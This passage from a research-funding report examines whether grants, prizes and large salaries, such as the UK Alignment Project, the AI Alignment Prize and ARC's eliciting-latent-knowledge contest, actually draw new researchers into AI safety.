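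Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through a call for technical research that it opened in February 2025. This spending presumably explains much of the rise in its technical AI safety giving that year.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, chose 27 projects for a $10 million AI safety programme in February 2025. It issued three more safety calls in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability, and the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. The third, run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $10 million. The first two closed in May, with decisions due in the summer, but Manifund found no announced winners from any of the three by 1 November. Long waits make it hard for professors to tell prospective students whether they can pay them.

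Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pooled money with several philanthropists to set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Four of them are universities. Two others, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, were already safety organisations, so their grants paid for more work from people in the field without moving anyone into it.

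The table compares these calls with the British and Canadian ones described below.

| Call | Sum awarded | Applications | Awards | Average award | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | Nearly 300 | 37 | $190,000 | Mostly AI researchers |
| OpenAI Fast Grants, 2023–24 | About $10 million | About 2,700 | 50 | $200,000 | University groups and graduate students |
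| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | No figure | 27 | $370,000 | Mainly academics |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 | Over $5 million | Over 100 | 11 | $460,000 | Universities, safety nonprofits and companies |
| Canada's Catalyst Grants, 2025 | $1 million | No figure | 10 | $100,000 | Established AI researchers |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Over £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | £450,000 (about $600,000) | Several disciplines |

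The average award in the British programme is about three times the average 2015 award, before adjusting for inflation, but only about 15% of the $4 million that Myers estimated it would take to get a researcher to change direction by 30%. If redirecting safety researchers takes anything like as much money as redirecting health researchers, nearly everyone who applied to these calls would have needed to change their research only slightly.

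### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made the most deliberate attempt to recruit from other disciplines. It opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By the count in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had funded only around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before, while ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, was already spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme.

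The fund later grew to £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won grants.

UK AISI wanted people from outside the field, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the research agenda into questions for each discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and suggests that readers go straight to their own subject. A cryptographer can therefore find out whether she has anything to contribute without first reading about neural networks for six months. The programme also sought work in economics, game theory, cognitive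 science and computational complexity.

UK AISI restated its problems in the terms of scientists' own fields. If Myers is right that familiarity matters more than money, this may have done more to attract applicants than a larger fund would have. UK AISI also recruited advisers whom these scientists might respect, including Shafi Goldwasser, one of the best-known cryptographers in the world, and Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University. Their visible involvement may help because a grant can't buy the approval of a scientist's peers.

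The first stage was fairly undemanding. Applicants had six weeks to describe the problem and the deliverables in up to 500 words each, and the budget in up to 200. UK AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal before a separate panel judged it. For a newcomer, a month of working with someone who knows alignment may be quite valuable even if the proposal fails.

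UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one application in 13 succeeded, as did more than half of those shortlisted. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI had hoped to notify applicants in November 2025 but announced the winners on 20 February 2026.

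Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and winners could also get advice from UK AISI's alignment researchers and computing power. The terms suit established institutions. Applicants had to belong to a university, nonprofit or company, and UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients have reported on agreed milestones. A large university can pay a postdoc for a few weeks before the money arrives, but a two-person nonprofit may struggle to. UK AISI also judged teams partly on their track record and asked for up to five earlier pieces of relevant work, which puts scientists from other fields at a disadvantage.

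When UK AISI announced the winners, it said a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but that round did not open. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. More than 700 applicants had missed out in the first round, and some had presumably begun to prepare for the second. Scientists already unsure about changing subject would have learned that the next grant may not come.

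### Postdocs, one-year awards and processors

Canada pays mainly for younger people to work with established ones. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects, announced in June 2025, that would each get $100,000 for one year and support up to two postdocs. CIFAR is a Canadian research organisation, and the government pays for the programme. Each project includes at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher CIFAR already supports. The professors keep their posts, and up to 20 postdocs get a year of work on what CIFAR counts as safety. This is a cheap way to train people, but $100,000 can hardly be enough to redirect a senior scientist's research group.

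AI Forge, a newer American programme, offers much more per project. DARPA (the defence research agency) and the National Science Foundation run it with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (establishing that a system is safe to use). According to Manifund, the programme's second cycle offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year, with initial abstracts due on 6 November 2026. These awards are larger than the extra $1 million a year in Myers's draft.

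AI Forge's award lasts only one year. An American doctorate takes about five, so a professor who won could not safely rely on the award to fund a new student's whole degree. She could hire postdocs or engineers, or buy computing time, and then go back to her old subject. AI Forge seems better suited to getting results from groups that are ready to start than to moving other groups into AI safety.

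Other programmes offer computing power. On 14 October 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used to train AI systems, promised British researchers computing access that it valued at $50 million a year for five years. Most of it is for the wider British AI safety and security research community, and some will go to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London and to Imperial College London. According to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, the purpose is to test the safety of AI agents and strengthen their safeguards.

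The amount is very large for this field, since each year's $50 million would cover MATS's computing allowance for about 520 fellows working all year round. Computing could also attract academics whom cash would not. A university machine learning group often can't afford to retrain a large model, so it has to study small ones or collaborate with a company. If its members can get the processors by studying safety, they can run experiments that were out of reach before, and changing subject may improve their publications instead of interrupting them.

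But processors help only some researchers. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists funded by the Alignment Project, are working on how rules, incentives and information could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and they probably need little computing. Researchers also can't use computing time to pay a postdoc. The same processors are just as useful for making AI more capable, so how much they advance safety research depends largely on how strictly NVIDIA and the universities define safety. The Oxford-led laboratory, for instance, develops methods that help AI systems learn, adapt and work with people, and much of that could be described as ordinary AI research.

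### New direction or new label?

A scientist can seek a grant without changing her research by describing her existing work in the funder's terms, and she has more reason to do so when a topic attracts more money. University fundraisers make this easier. In March 2026 Ohio State held a seminar to brief its staff on AI grants. Its *Event Recap* (2026) lists two safety calls from Schmidt Sciences alongside two others, one for alternatives to today's AI processors and one for predicting how materials behave. Someone at the seminar could reasonably have seen the safety calls as another way to pay for research she already wanted to do.

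None of the British, Canadian and AI Safety Fund announcements gives the share of winners who had worked on safety before. The individual projects suggest a mixture. Among the Canadian grant winners, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for automated chemistry laboratories, and Gauthier Gidel is adapting attacks on image-recognition systems to find weaknesses in language models. Both projects are close to their leaders' existing expertise and could improve safety. A third group is building a tool to detect foreign interference in politics, which is worthwhile but has little to do with the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

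The three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the Alignment Project also differ in how far their leaders had to move from their previous work. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads one of them, had already founded a safety nonprofit and advises the programme, so the grant didn't recruit him to the field. Bergemann and Morris have applied the tools of their field to a new problem, as UK AISI hoped economists would.

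The third case is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, helped develop a training method with more predictable outcomes than the usual ones. She and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli will now test it on a larger scale and see whether it can steer a model towards better-aligned behaviour. The method already existed, and a funder with no interest in safety might have paid for the larger test, since the researchers also hope the method will speed up training. Only the steering experiments look like new alignment work.

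Donors can adjust a grant's cost for work the scientists would have done anyway. Suppose a typical £450,000 project is 70% such work and 30% new safety research. The donor is paying £450,000 for £135,000 worth of new safety research, or £3.33 for each pound's worth. That is still acceptable if the scientists are very good and the donor couldn't have hired them any other way, but it is a poor bargain if a safety nonprofit with a funding gap could have done the same work.

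Relabelled research can still be useful. If an existing cryptographic technique solves an alignment problem, it doesn't matter that its inventor never changed direction. She may not have known the problem existed, in which case the grant helps by connecting her technique to it. UK AISI's approach also involves a trade-off. Writing the questions in each discipline's own terms attracts more researchers because they can change their work less, but it also means that some will hardly change it at all.

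Funders could measure how far recipients' research moves by comparing what each of them published before and after the grant with the text of the call. As with fellowships, they would need to do the same for applicants who narrowly missed out, such as the 41 whom UK AISI shortlisted and then turned down. But those 41 had already received a month of help from a sponsor, so the comparison would not capture the effect of that help.

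### After the grant ends

Even a scientist who really changes direction may change back. In Myers's data, grants stopped affecting what people studied within about five years. If the Alignment Project's winners do the same, most will have returned to their old subjects by about 2031. UK AISI announced their grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to know. The institute requires a final report on findings, deliverables and impact, but a report submitted as the grant ends can't show what its author will be studying three years later.

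Scientists who stay in a new field also have to find their next grant there. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose renewals came late. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying less to staff. Laboratories with other grants cut less. A professor who has moved entirely into AI safety may have given up her other grants, so she has a good reason to continue some research in her old subject.

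The funders' record so far gives a professor more reason to hesitate before moving to AI safety. The AI Safety Fund is putting its remaining money into narrow, urgent projects. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 call, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, according to Manifund, including $1 million to the media company HITRECORD. The institute no longer accepts unsolicited requests for research money and has paused its doctoral fellowship. Coefficient Giving's growing budget may more than make up for this, but the professor would then depend on one funder.

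The 2015 grants are the best available test of whether scientists stay in AI safety. Their 37 lead researchers have had eleven years to continue in the field or leave it, and their publications are public, so somebody could check in a few weeks who stayed. A fair count would also include the students and postdocs the grants paid for, because a professor may return to her old subject after training two people who stay in AI safety.

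## Do prizes attract people who would not otherwise take part?

Prizes have led some people to write up AI safety research they might otherwise have left unfinished, but there is much less evidence that prizes bring newcomers into the field permanently. The best-documented contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew more than 40 entries at first, but within a year hardly anyone was entering. Most of its money went to people who already worked on alignment.

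### Paying only for results

Prizes let a funder pay whoever succeeds, whereas grants require it to guess in advance who will. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner but a right answer is easy to recognise. Mathematical proofs are like this because checking one takes far less work than finding it, whereas a policy proposal is easier to think of than to judge.

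The main appeal of prizes for recruitment is that they don't depend on a CV. A physicist rejected by MATS can still do research and enter it in a contest.

But she then bears the risk that the funder has avoided. She will want to enter only if:

p × V + R > w × h

Here p is her chance of winning a prize worth V, and R is the value of anything else she gets from entering, such as feedback or a reputation. The work takes h hours, and an hour of her time is worth w. Even if the left side is larger, she may not be able to afford to enter, because she can't pay this month's rent with a 15% chance of $5,000. Delaney also argues that the people a funder hopes to reach may be too poor or too cautious to gamble on a prize.

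A funder announces an inducement prize before the work starts, so the prize can change what people decide to do. A retroactive prize rewards finished work that nobody was promised a prize for, so it can't have caused that work. It can still encourage later work if people come to expect more prizes like it.

Delaney thinks prizes may suit the new donors from AI companies, whose investments have been growing fast. If a donor's shares double in value in a year, $1 million of shares today can fund a $2 million prize next year. A reader objected that an entrant who could earn the same return would value that prize at only $1 million today, which cancels the saving. Few students can earn that much, but a student living on her savings has other reasons to want the money now. She also has to trust that the donor will still be able to pay. Delaney advises setting up prizes through an organisation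 that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, people were still waiting for grants it had promised.

### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work. They offered $5,000 for new, publicly posted work that advanced understanding of alignment. The money came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

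The organisers had more than 40 entries by the end of December and tripled the prize money to $15,000. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2018), named six winners in *Announcement*. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won $5,000 for a post classifying the ways a measure can stop being useful once people aim at it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Five others won $2,000 each. One of them also worked at MIRI, two worked at the Foundational Research Institute (another small research organisation), and two had no affiliation. So four of the six already had jobs at organisations in or near the field.

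The $15,000 in prize money averaged less than $375 for each of the more than 40 entries, and at least 34 entrants got nothing. If an entry took 40 hours, the average return was less than $9.40 an hour. The return must have looked worse when they started, because the organisers had promised only $5,000, or about $3 an hour with 40 entrants. A few months earlier, Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, had offered independent researchers $10,000 a month, or about $58 an hour for a 40-hour week.

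The prize looks like a bargain for the funder if the losing entries were worth having. Forty entries at 40 hours each is 1,600 hours of work, which would have cost about $92,000 at the rate of Christiano's grants. But those grants went to people he had chosen, so the hours may not be comparable.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) received 37 entries in the second round and again raised the total prize money, from $10,000 to $15,000. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the $5,000 first prize for a long paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned. Everitt was at the Australian National University (ANU) and DeepMind, and Hutter was a professor at ANU. Garrabrant won $4,000, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute won $3,000. Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI, who had also won in the first round, won $2,000. Alex Zhu, the only unaffiliated winner, won $1,000.

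Only 12 people entered the third round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The organisers gave Kosoy $7,500 for an essay setting out her research agenda, and gave Alexander Turner, a doctoral student, $2,500 for two posts on how to stop an AI causing unwanted side effects. The organisers thought the round might have been too short, so they kept the fourth open until the end of the year.

The longer round drew ten entries. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded $7,500 to Turner and $7,500 jointly to Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each. The organisers then ended the prize.

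| Round | Entries | Prize money | Awards | Average per entry | Average per hour, at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 | 6 | Under $375 | Under $9.40 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 | $10 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 (people) | $10,000 | 2 | $833 | $21 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 | $50 |

LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists a total of $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won awards worth $38,000 of this, including an award Garrabrant shared with Demski.

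The average return rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. Some of the fall comes from how entries were counted, because the organisers counted people rather than entries in the third round and allowed one entry each in the fourth. Entrants also couldn't know how many others would enter. Even so, if people had entered mainly in the hope of winning money, news of the good odds should have brought some of them back.

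### Why the organisers stopped

One of the organisers said in the comments that the prize offered too little money and prestige. He thought that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that a prize with fewer entries carries less prestige and so attracts fewer entries the next time. He thought ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He also said that working on a project that had stopped growing wasn't much fun.

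Several readers wanted the prize to continue. One pointed out that fewer entries meant better odds for each entrant, so the number of entries should settle above zero, and that the organisers could keep the money if a round produced nothing good. The same reader suggested that prizes might work if they paid out often enough for a productive researcher to live on them. The Alignment Prize paid far less than that, since all four rounds together would have covered six months of one person's time at Christiano's rate.

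Another reader guessed that about 30 early entrants would not otherwise have tried alignment research, and that they gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. This reader had felt the same way in the second round. The figure is just the difference between the number of entries in the first and last rounds, but the explanation is believable. In the formula, p was close to zero for a beginner competing with MIRI's staff, however few people entered.

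Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and asked people to pester him if he didn't. They did so several times, and one later looked for the write-up but couldn't find it.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

When readers asked whether the prize had caused any of the winning work, Garrabrant said that his post on Goodhart's law had been about 20% finished for months. He said he probably would not have finished it without the prize, and that writing it led him to publish more. The third round's winning essayist said much the same. She usually published only work with substantial theorems, but an essay seemed suitable for this prize. Both already worked on alignment, so the prize led people in the field to write more but did not bring in new people.

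A reader called SilentCal came closer to being a recruit. He said the prize had moved him to put some real effort into alignment, though he was confident the money wasn't the reason. He took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs like him. Everitt, too, said the recognition mattered more to him than the money.

Turner's case is weaker evidence that the prize attracted someone new, because he was already entering the field when he won. During the third round he was doing coursework and research on designing molecules, and he worked on alignment in his spare time for perhaps five to ten hours a week. But he had developed the idea behind one of his winning posts for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. When he won again, CHAI (2019) described him as a former intern. He stayed in the field, as a funder would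 hope, and later worked on alignment at Google DeepMind.

Readers disagreed about the first prize in the second round. One saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already in progress if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise happen. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money. He said that paying only for work that depended on the prize would save him some money, but every winner would then have to make it look as though they had needed it. Another reader agreed that funders should reward output, whatever caused it.

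After the Alignment Prize ended, one reader thought it had failed because most of the winners would have done the work anyway. Someone else replied that this was bound to happen at first. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, the best outsiders will need more than a year to see that the money is reliable and then become good enough to win it. On this view, funders should commit to several years of prizes from the start. The Alignment Prize lasted only 14 months, so it didn't test the idea.

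Christiano's argument is a good one if the aim is to reward researchers fairly, but a donor who wants more people in the field has to consider whether the winner was already working in it. One reader proposed subtracting any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. Another suggested smaller payments for good attempts that didn't win. By the end of the discussion, someone who seems to have been an organiser had concluded that beginners need gradual rewards rather than one high-stakes competition, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, which is roughly what fellowships now provide, might work better.

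### Bigger prizes, narrower tasks

Later contests offered more money and usually set a more specific task. In early 2022, ARC asked for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond, and the diamond's owner wants the AI to tell her if a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. ARC answered proposals with counterexamples, so even losing entrants could learn of a case in which their method would fail.

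ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards for the first 30 proposals, which came from 25 people, about three in ten of whom won something. According to LessWrong, ARC received 197 entries in total and awarded $274,000, split between 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The largest first-round award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics, who later worked on alignment at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, another winner, already worked at OpenAI and later ran ARC. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

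Marks may be the best example of a prize-winner who moved into the field and stayed, though he might have done so without the contest. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) lists a $72,000 Long-Term Future Fund grant for a retreat after the contest, where ARC's winners could do research and meet each other. That is about a quarter of what ARC spent on the prizes.

The Alignment Awards, launched later in 2022, were for essays of up to 1,000 words on either goal misgeneralisation or corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. Corrigibility roughly means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Half the marks were for how well the proposal dealt with a core problem or otherwise advanced alignment, and a quarter for how well the entrant explained its limitations.

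The contest's choice of judges may have put off established scientists. One machine learning researcher skimmed the four judges' publications and found only one first-author paper at a leading conference. He thought people in the field would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but couldn't find one senior researcher who took its ideas seriously. The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems, and that the contest wasn't mainly aimed at established researchers. A panel of famous professors might have attracted better-known entrants but been worse at recognising a good answer.

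The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) avoided some of this trouble with SafeBench, a competition to build benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition received nearly 100 submissions and offered $250,000 in prizes, which Schmidt Sciences funded. Three of the eight winners received $50,000 each, including Cybench, a set of tasks that measures how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. Academics often publish benchmarks, so a research group could enter SafeBench without changing its usual work much. That made it easy to try safety work, but it also means that many entrants may have built something similar without the prize.

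Open Philanthropy ran its 2023 worldviews contest for a different purpose, to find arguments that might change its own mind about AI risk. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and six winners, which received between $25,000 and $50,000 each. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* puts the total at $225,000. Several winning essays argued that the danger was smaller or further off than Open Philanthropy believed. One pointed out that financial markets didn't seem to be pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the chance of deceptive alignment (a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals) below 1%. A funder can learn a lot from such essays, but people who argue that the problem is probably small don't seem likely to make a career of working on it.

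Open Philanthropy also gave a separate, retroactive prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament it had not funded. By then, Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Those grants, rather than the prize, could pay people to do more of this work.

| Contest | Task | Prize money | Entries | Average per entry | Winners |
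|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Any new work on alignment | $60,000 | About 100 | $600 | Mostly people already in the field |
| ARC, 2022 | Get an AI to report what it knows | $274,000 | 197 | $1,400 | Students and AI researchers, among others |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Build a safety benchmark | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | $2,500 | Research teams |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Challenge the funder's views on AI risk | $225,000 | 135 | $1,700 | Writers of essays, many of them sceptical |

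Even the highest average here, $2,500, would cover only about a week of work at Christiano's 2017 rate, and a good benchmark takes a team months to build. Entrants must have already had salaries or been working mainly for something else, such as a publication or their own interest in the problem. The people a grant would help most, those who need the money to live on, can't enter on those terms.

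A contest can offer a job as well as money. ALTER, a nonprofit, promised $50,000 for the best contribution to the learning-theoretic research agenda by October 2023, and said it might offer the winner a research post. Kosoy had set out this agenda in her prize-winning essay five years earlier. For a newcomer, the possible job could be worth more than the prize, and ALTER could see a substantial piece of work before hiring anyone.

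### Grants and prizes from the same fund

The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) gives both grants and retroactive prizes for work on corrigibility. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, runs it as an unpaid volunteer with money from Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment work. The fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, split about evenly between grants and prizes.

Nobody has to apply for the Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes, because Harms looks for good work on corrigibility and accepts suggestions. According to Manifund, the fund paid $27,000 in prizes in July and $48,000 at the end of September, and hopes to give more than $60,000 in December. Harms mentions in a comment on the fund's announcement that some of the money has gone to a critic of corrigibility. The fund calls these prizes retroactive, but it announced in advance that it would reward work done in 2026, so the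 later prizes are also partly inducements.

The Corrigibility Research Fund gave its grants mainly to newcomers. More than 100 people applied in the first round, asking for about $2.5 million in total, and the fund awarded $132,000 to eight projects. Going by the fund's descriptions, six of the projects are led by people who are new to the field or still moving into it, and these received $92,000. Their leaders include the founder of a robotics company, a palliative care physician who asked for $1,500, and an undergraduate who got $3,000 to try training a model to be corrigible. The other two grants went to researchers who had already published on alignment.

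So a small fund can reach outsiders quickly, at least with grants. The comparison with the Alignment Prize isn't quite fair, because Harms was looking for outsiders, while Mowshowitz and Slepnev were looking for the best work. Money may not have been what first attracted the newcomers, either. Two of them had contacted Harms after hearing him on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One of the two did so in March, before the fund existed, though the grant does let him work on corrigibility full-time.

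Harms awarded these grants only in autumn 2026, so it is too soon to know who will stay. He thinks many grantees may not produce much, and worries that the most promising could end up at Anthropic or otherwise help make AI more capable.

The fund plans to combine the two payments, using a grant to start a project and prizes to support it more fully if the work turns out well. Harms would also like investors to pay researchers up front in return for a share of any later prize. That would move the risk from the researcher to someone who can afford it. But investors would have to believe that the prizes will continue, and the fund says it can't guarantee its own future.

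### Would a billion dollars do better?

If small prizes attract few newcomers, perhaps the answer is an enormous one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered this in the autumn of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was suggesting that such prizes might be worth funding. A prize of tens of millions of dollars or more might tempt leading mathematicians and computer scientists to look at alignment. Their interest would make the subject more respectable, and some of them might stay. (Donors have also thought of simply offering famous mathematicians a salary.)

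The researcher spent about 16 hours on the study and called its results very preliminary, but it includes one of the few attempts to quantify the idea. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The researcher starts from an estimate that people have spent a million hours on one of them, P versus NP, and multiplies by seven to get 7 million hours for the whole set. They then guess how an alignment prize would compare.

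| Outcome | Research hours gained | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (1/40 of the Millennium Prizes' hours) | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Very good (1/4 of their hours, a 5% chance) | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

The second column shows the costs if a $100 million prize attracted as much work as a $1 billion one. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's $100,000 a year for one person comes to roughly $50 an hour. By that standard, a giant prize is very expensive except in the best case. The study suggests that high salaries for alignment researchers might be better, because they pay for people's full-time attention.

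The estimate is too pessimistic in one way. It divides the whole prize by the hours worked, but the funder pays only if somebody wins. If there is a 10% chance that anyone will claim a $100 million prize, its expected cost is $10 million, and the median price falls to $57 an hour plus the cost of running the contest.

The estimate is too optimistic in another respect, which matters more for recruitment. Most of the hours spent on the Millennium Problems would surely have been spent without the prizes. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, since 1859, and Grigori Perelman, the first person to solve any of the seven, refused the money. If only a tenth of the hours in the table were due to the prize, each additional hour would cost ten times as much.

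Mathematicians also agree on what counts as a proof. Delaney mentions a possible prize worth billions for solving alignment, paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with great confidence that someone has done it, but he prefers to reward smaller advances. Rethink Priorities warns that strong people may not enter if winning means only that "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work". A more exact rule is easier to exploit. If the prize goes to whatever method passes a certain test, people will look for the simplest way to pass it, which may have little to do with making an AI safe.

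A large prize also wastes effort, because competing teams have a reason to keep early results and failed attempts to themselves and so repeat each other's work on intermediate problems. Delaney suggests paying for partial results on condition that the winners share them. ARC's plan to publish the proposals it received, along with its counterexamples to them, was a cheaper way to share such results, but it could help only people who started after the deadline.

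If a famous prize attracted 10,000 entries and an expert needed an hour to dismiss each one, reading them would take five years of one researcher's working time, and the people able to judge them are the scarcest in the field. In Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms says that about three quarters of the applications he received were not promising, and he was offering far less than a billion dollars. He read them all himself and then had an AI model assess each one separately. Delaney expects better AI to take over more of this work, which would make large contests easier to run. But a donor who relies on an AI to decide whether somebody has solved alignment would already need to trust that AI a great deal.

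These problems are less serious for narrower targets. Delaney's favourite candidate is hardware that would let inspectors verify how a data centre uses its processors, because an engineer can specify what the device must do and then test it. Some interpretability work also has a clear test of success. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model that its makers had deliberately tampered with. Rethink Priorities reports advice to hold several $10 million contests instead of one for $100 million, so that each could appeal to a different group, such as mathematicians or philosophers.

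### Medals and money

Prizes have brought out new work in other fields. The economic historians Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which gave awards for farm machinery and other inventions between 1839 and 1939. The prizes strongly increased the number of entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents at the time. The effect on patents was clearest when the society chose its categories by a fixed rotation. This is good evidence because the society could not then choose a category because inventors were already excited about it. They also concluded that the prizes had not merely drawn inventors away from other work.

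Research on agricultural prizes found that medals mattered more than cash. A manufacturer could put a medal in its advertisements, and farmers knew what it meant. The Alignment Prize had no such reputation, and its organisers couldn't buy one. Rethink Priorities cites an earlier review by its own staff that found only a weak relationship between a prize's size and its prestige, so a donor can't count on a very large sum to make alignment research prestigious. Recruiting judges whom mathematicians admire might do more and would cost much less.

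The lesson for alignment is limited because alignment research is harder to judge than a reaping machine, which the society's judges could watch at work in a field. The self-driving car races that DARPA held in the 2000s were also easy to judge, because a car either finished the course or didn't. Delaney credits the races with bringing varied talent into work on self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won in 2005, went on to start Google's self-driving car project, though he was already a roboticist. An industry was ready to hire people like him, while most entrants to alignment contests had nothing comparable.

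Familiarity with the topic seems to matter for prizes, as it did for Myers's health researchers. Oliver Zhang of CAIS told Rethink Priorities that CAIS's earlier contests drew more participants when the topic was part of mainstream machine learning. He suggested that a donor wait for a well-cited paper to define a problem before putting a huge prize on it. Such a prize would attract more established scientists, but mostly to questions close to those they already study.

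Some prizes in AI safety aren't meant to recruit anyone. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI developers help check each other's security under independent supervision. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more if other donors put in twice as much. The companies already employ people who could carry out the inspections, and the prize gives the companies a reason to allow them.

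## Can leading mathematicians be hired to work on AI safety?

Nobody seems to have tested whether offering a leading mathematician a fortune would draw them into AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who won mathematics' most prestigious prize in July 2026, says he moved into the field because he was worried about AI. After he moved, a donor began paying for an institute that Tsimerman hopes will bring in others.

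### The proposal to pay Terence Tao

Around 2021 and 2022, people on alignment research forums repeatedly suggested offering Terence Tao millions of dollars to work on alignment. Tao is a professor at UCLA who won the Fields Medal, roughly the mathematicians' Nobel Prize, in 2006. Many of the people who named him were using him as an example of anyone with similar ability.

Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested paying about $5 million for a year's work. A panel of leading alignment researchers would invite only the people they most wanted, from any field. Invitees could start with a two-week retreat, and a contract might last as little as three months. Unlike prize money, the payment wouldn't depend on results. The scheme could also compensate employers, for example by paying UCLA $5 million alongside $10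 million for Tao.

Colbourn expected AI to become dangerous soon, and he thought a lone genius could do more about alignment than about most large problems. A new source of energy still needs many people to build it everywhere, whereas a proof that an AI design is safe might only have to convince the small group building the first such system. This assumes that alignment has a solution of that kind, which nobody has established.

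He also doubted that mathematicians were as indifferent to money as people claimed. Someone who doesn't want a bigger house might still want $5 million to fund scholarships or start an institute. Other supporters cared more about whom Tao would attract than about what he might discover, because each respected academic who takes alignment seriously makes the next one easier to persuade.

Colbourn was about to publish the proposal when FTX collapsed, and he held it back until March 2023. By then he thought a worldwide halt to advanced AI development was more urgent. He had also approached people and organisations privately, and none of them would take on the proposal.

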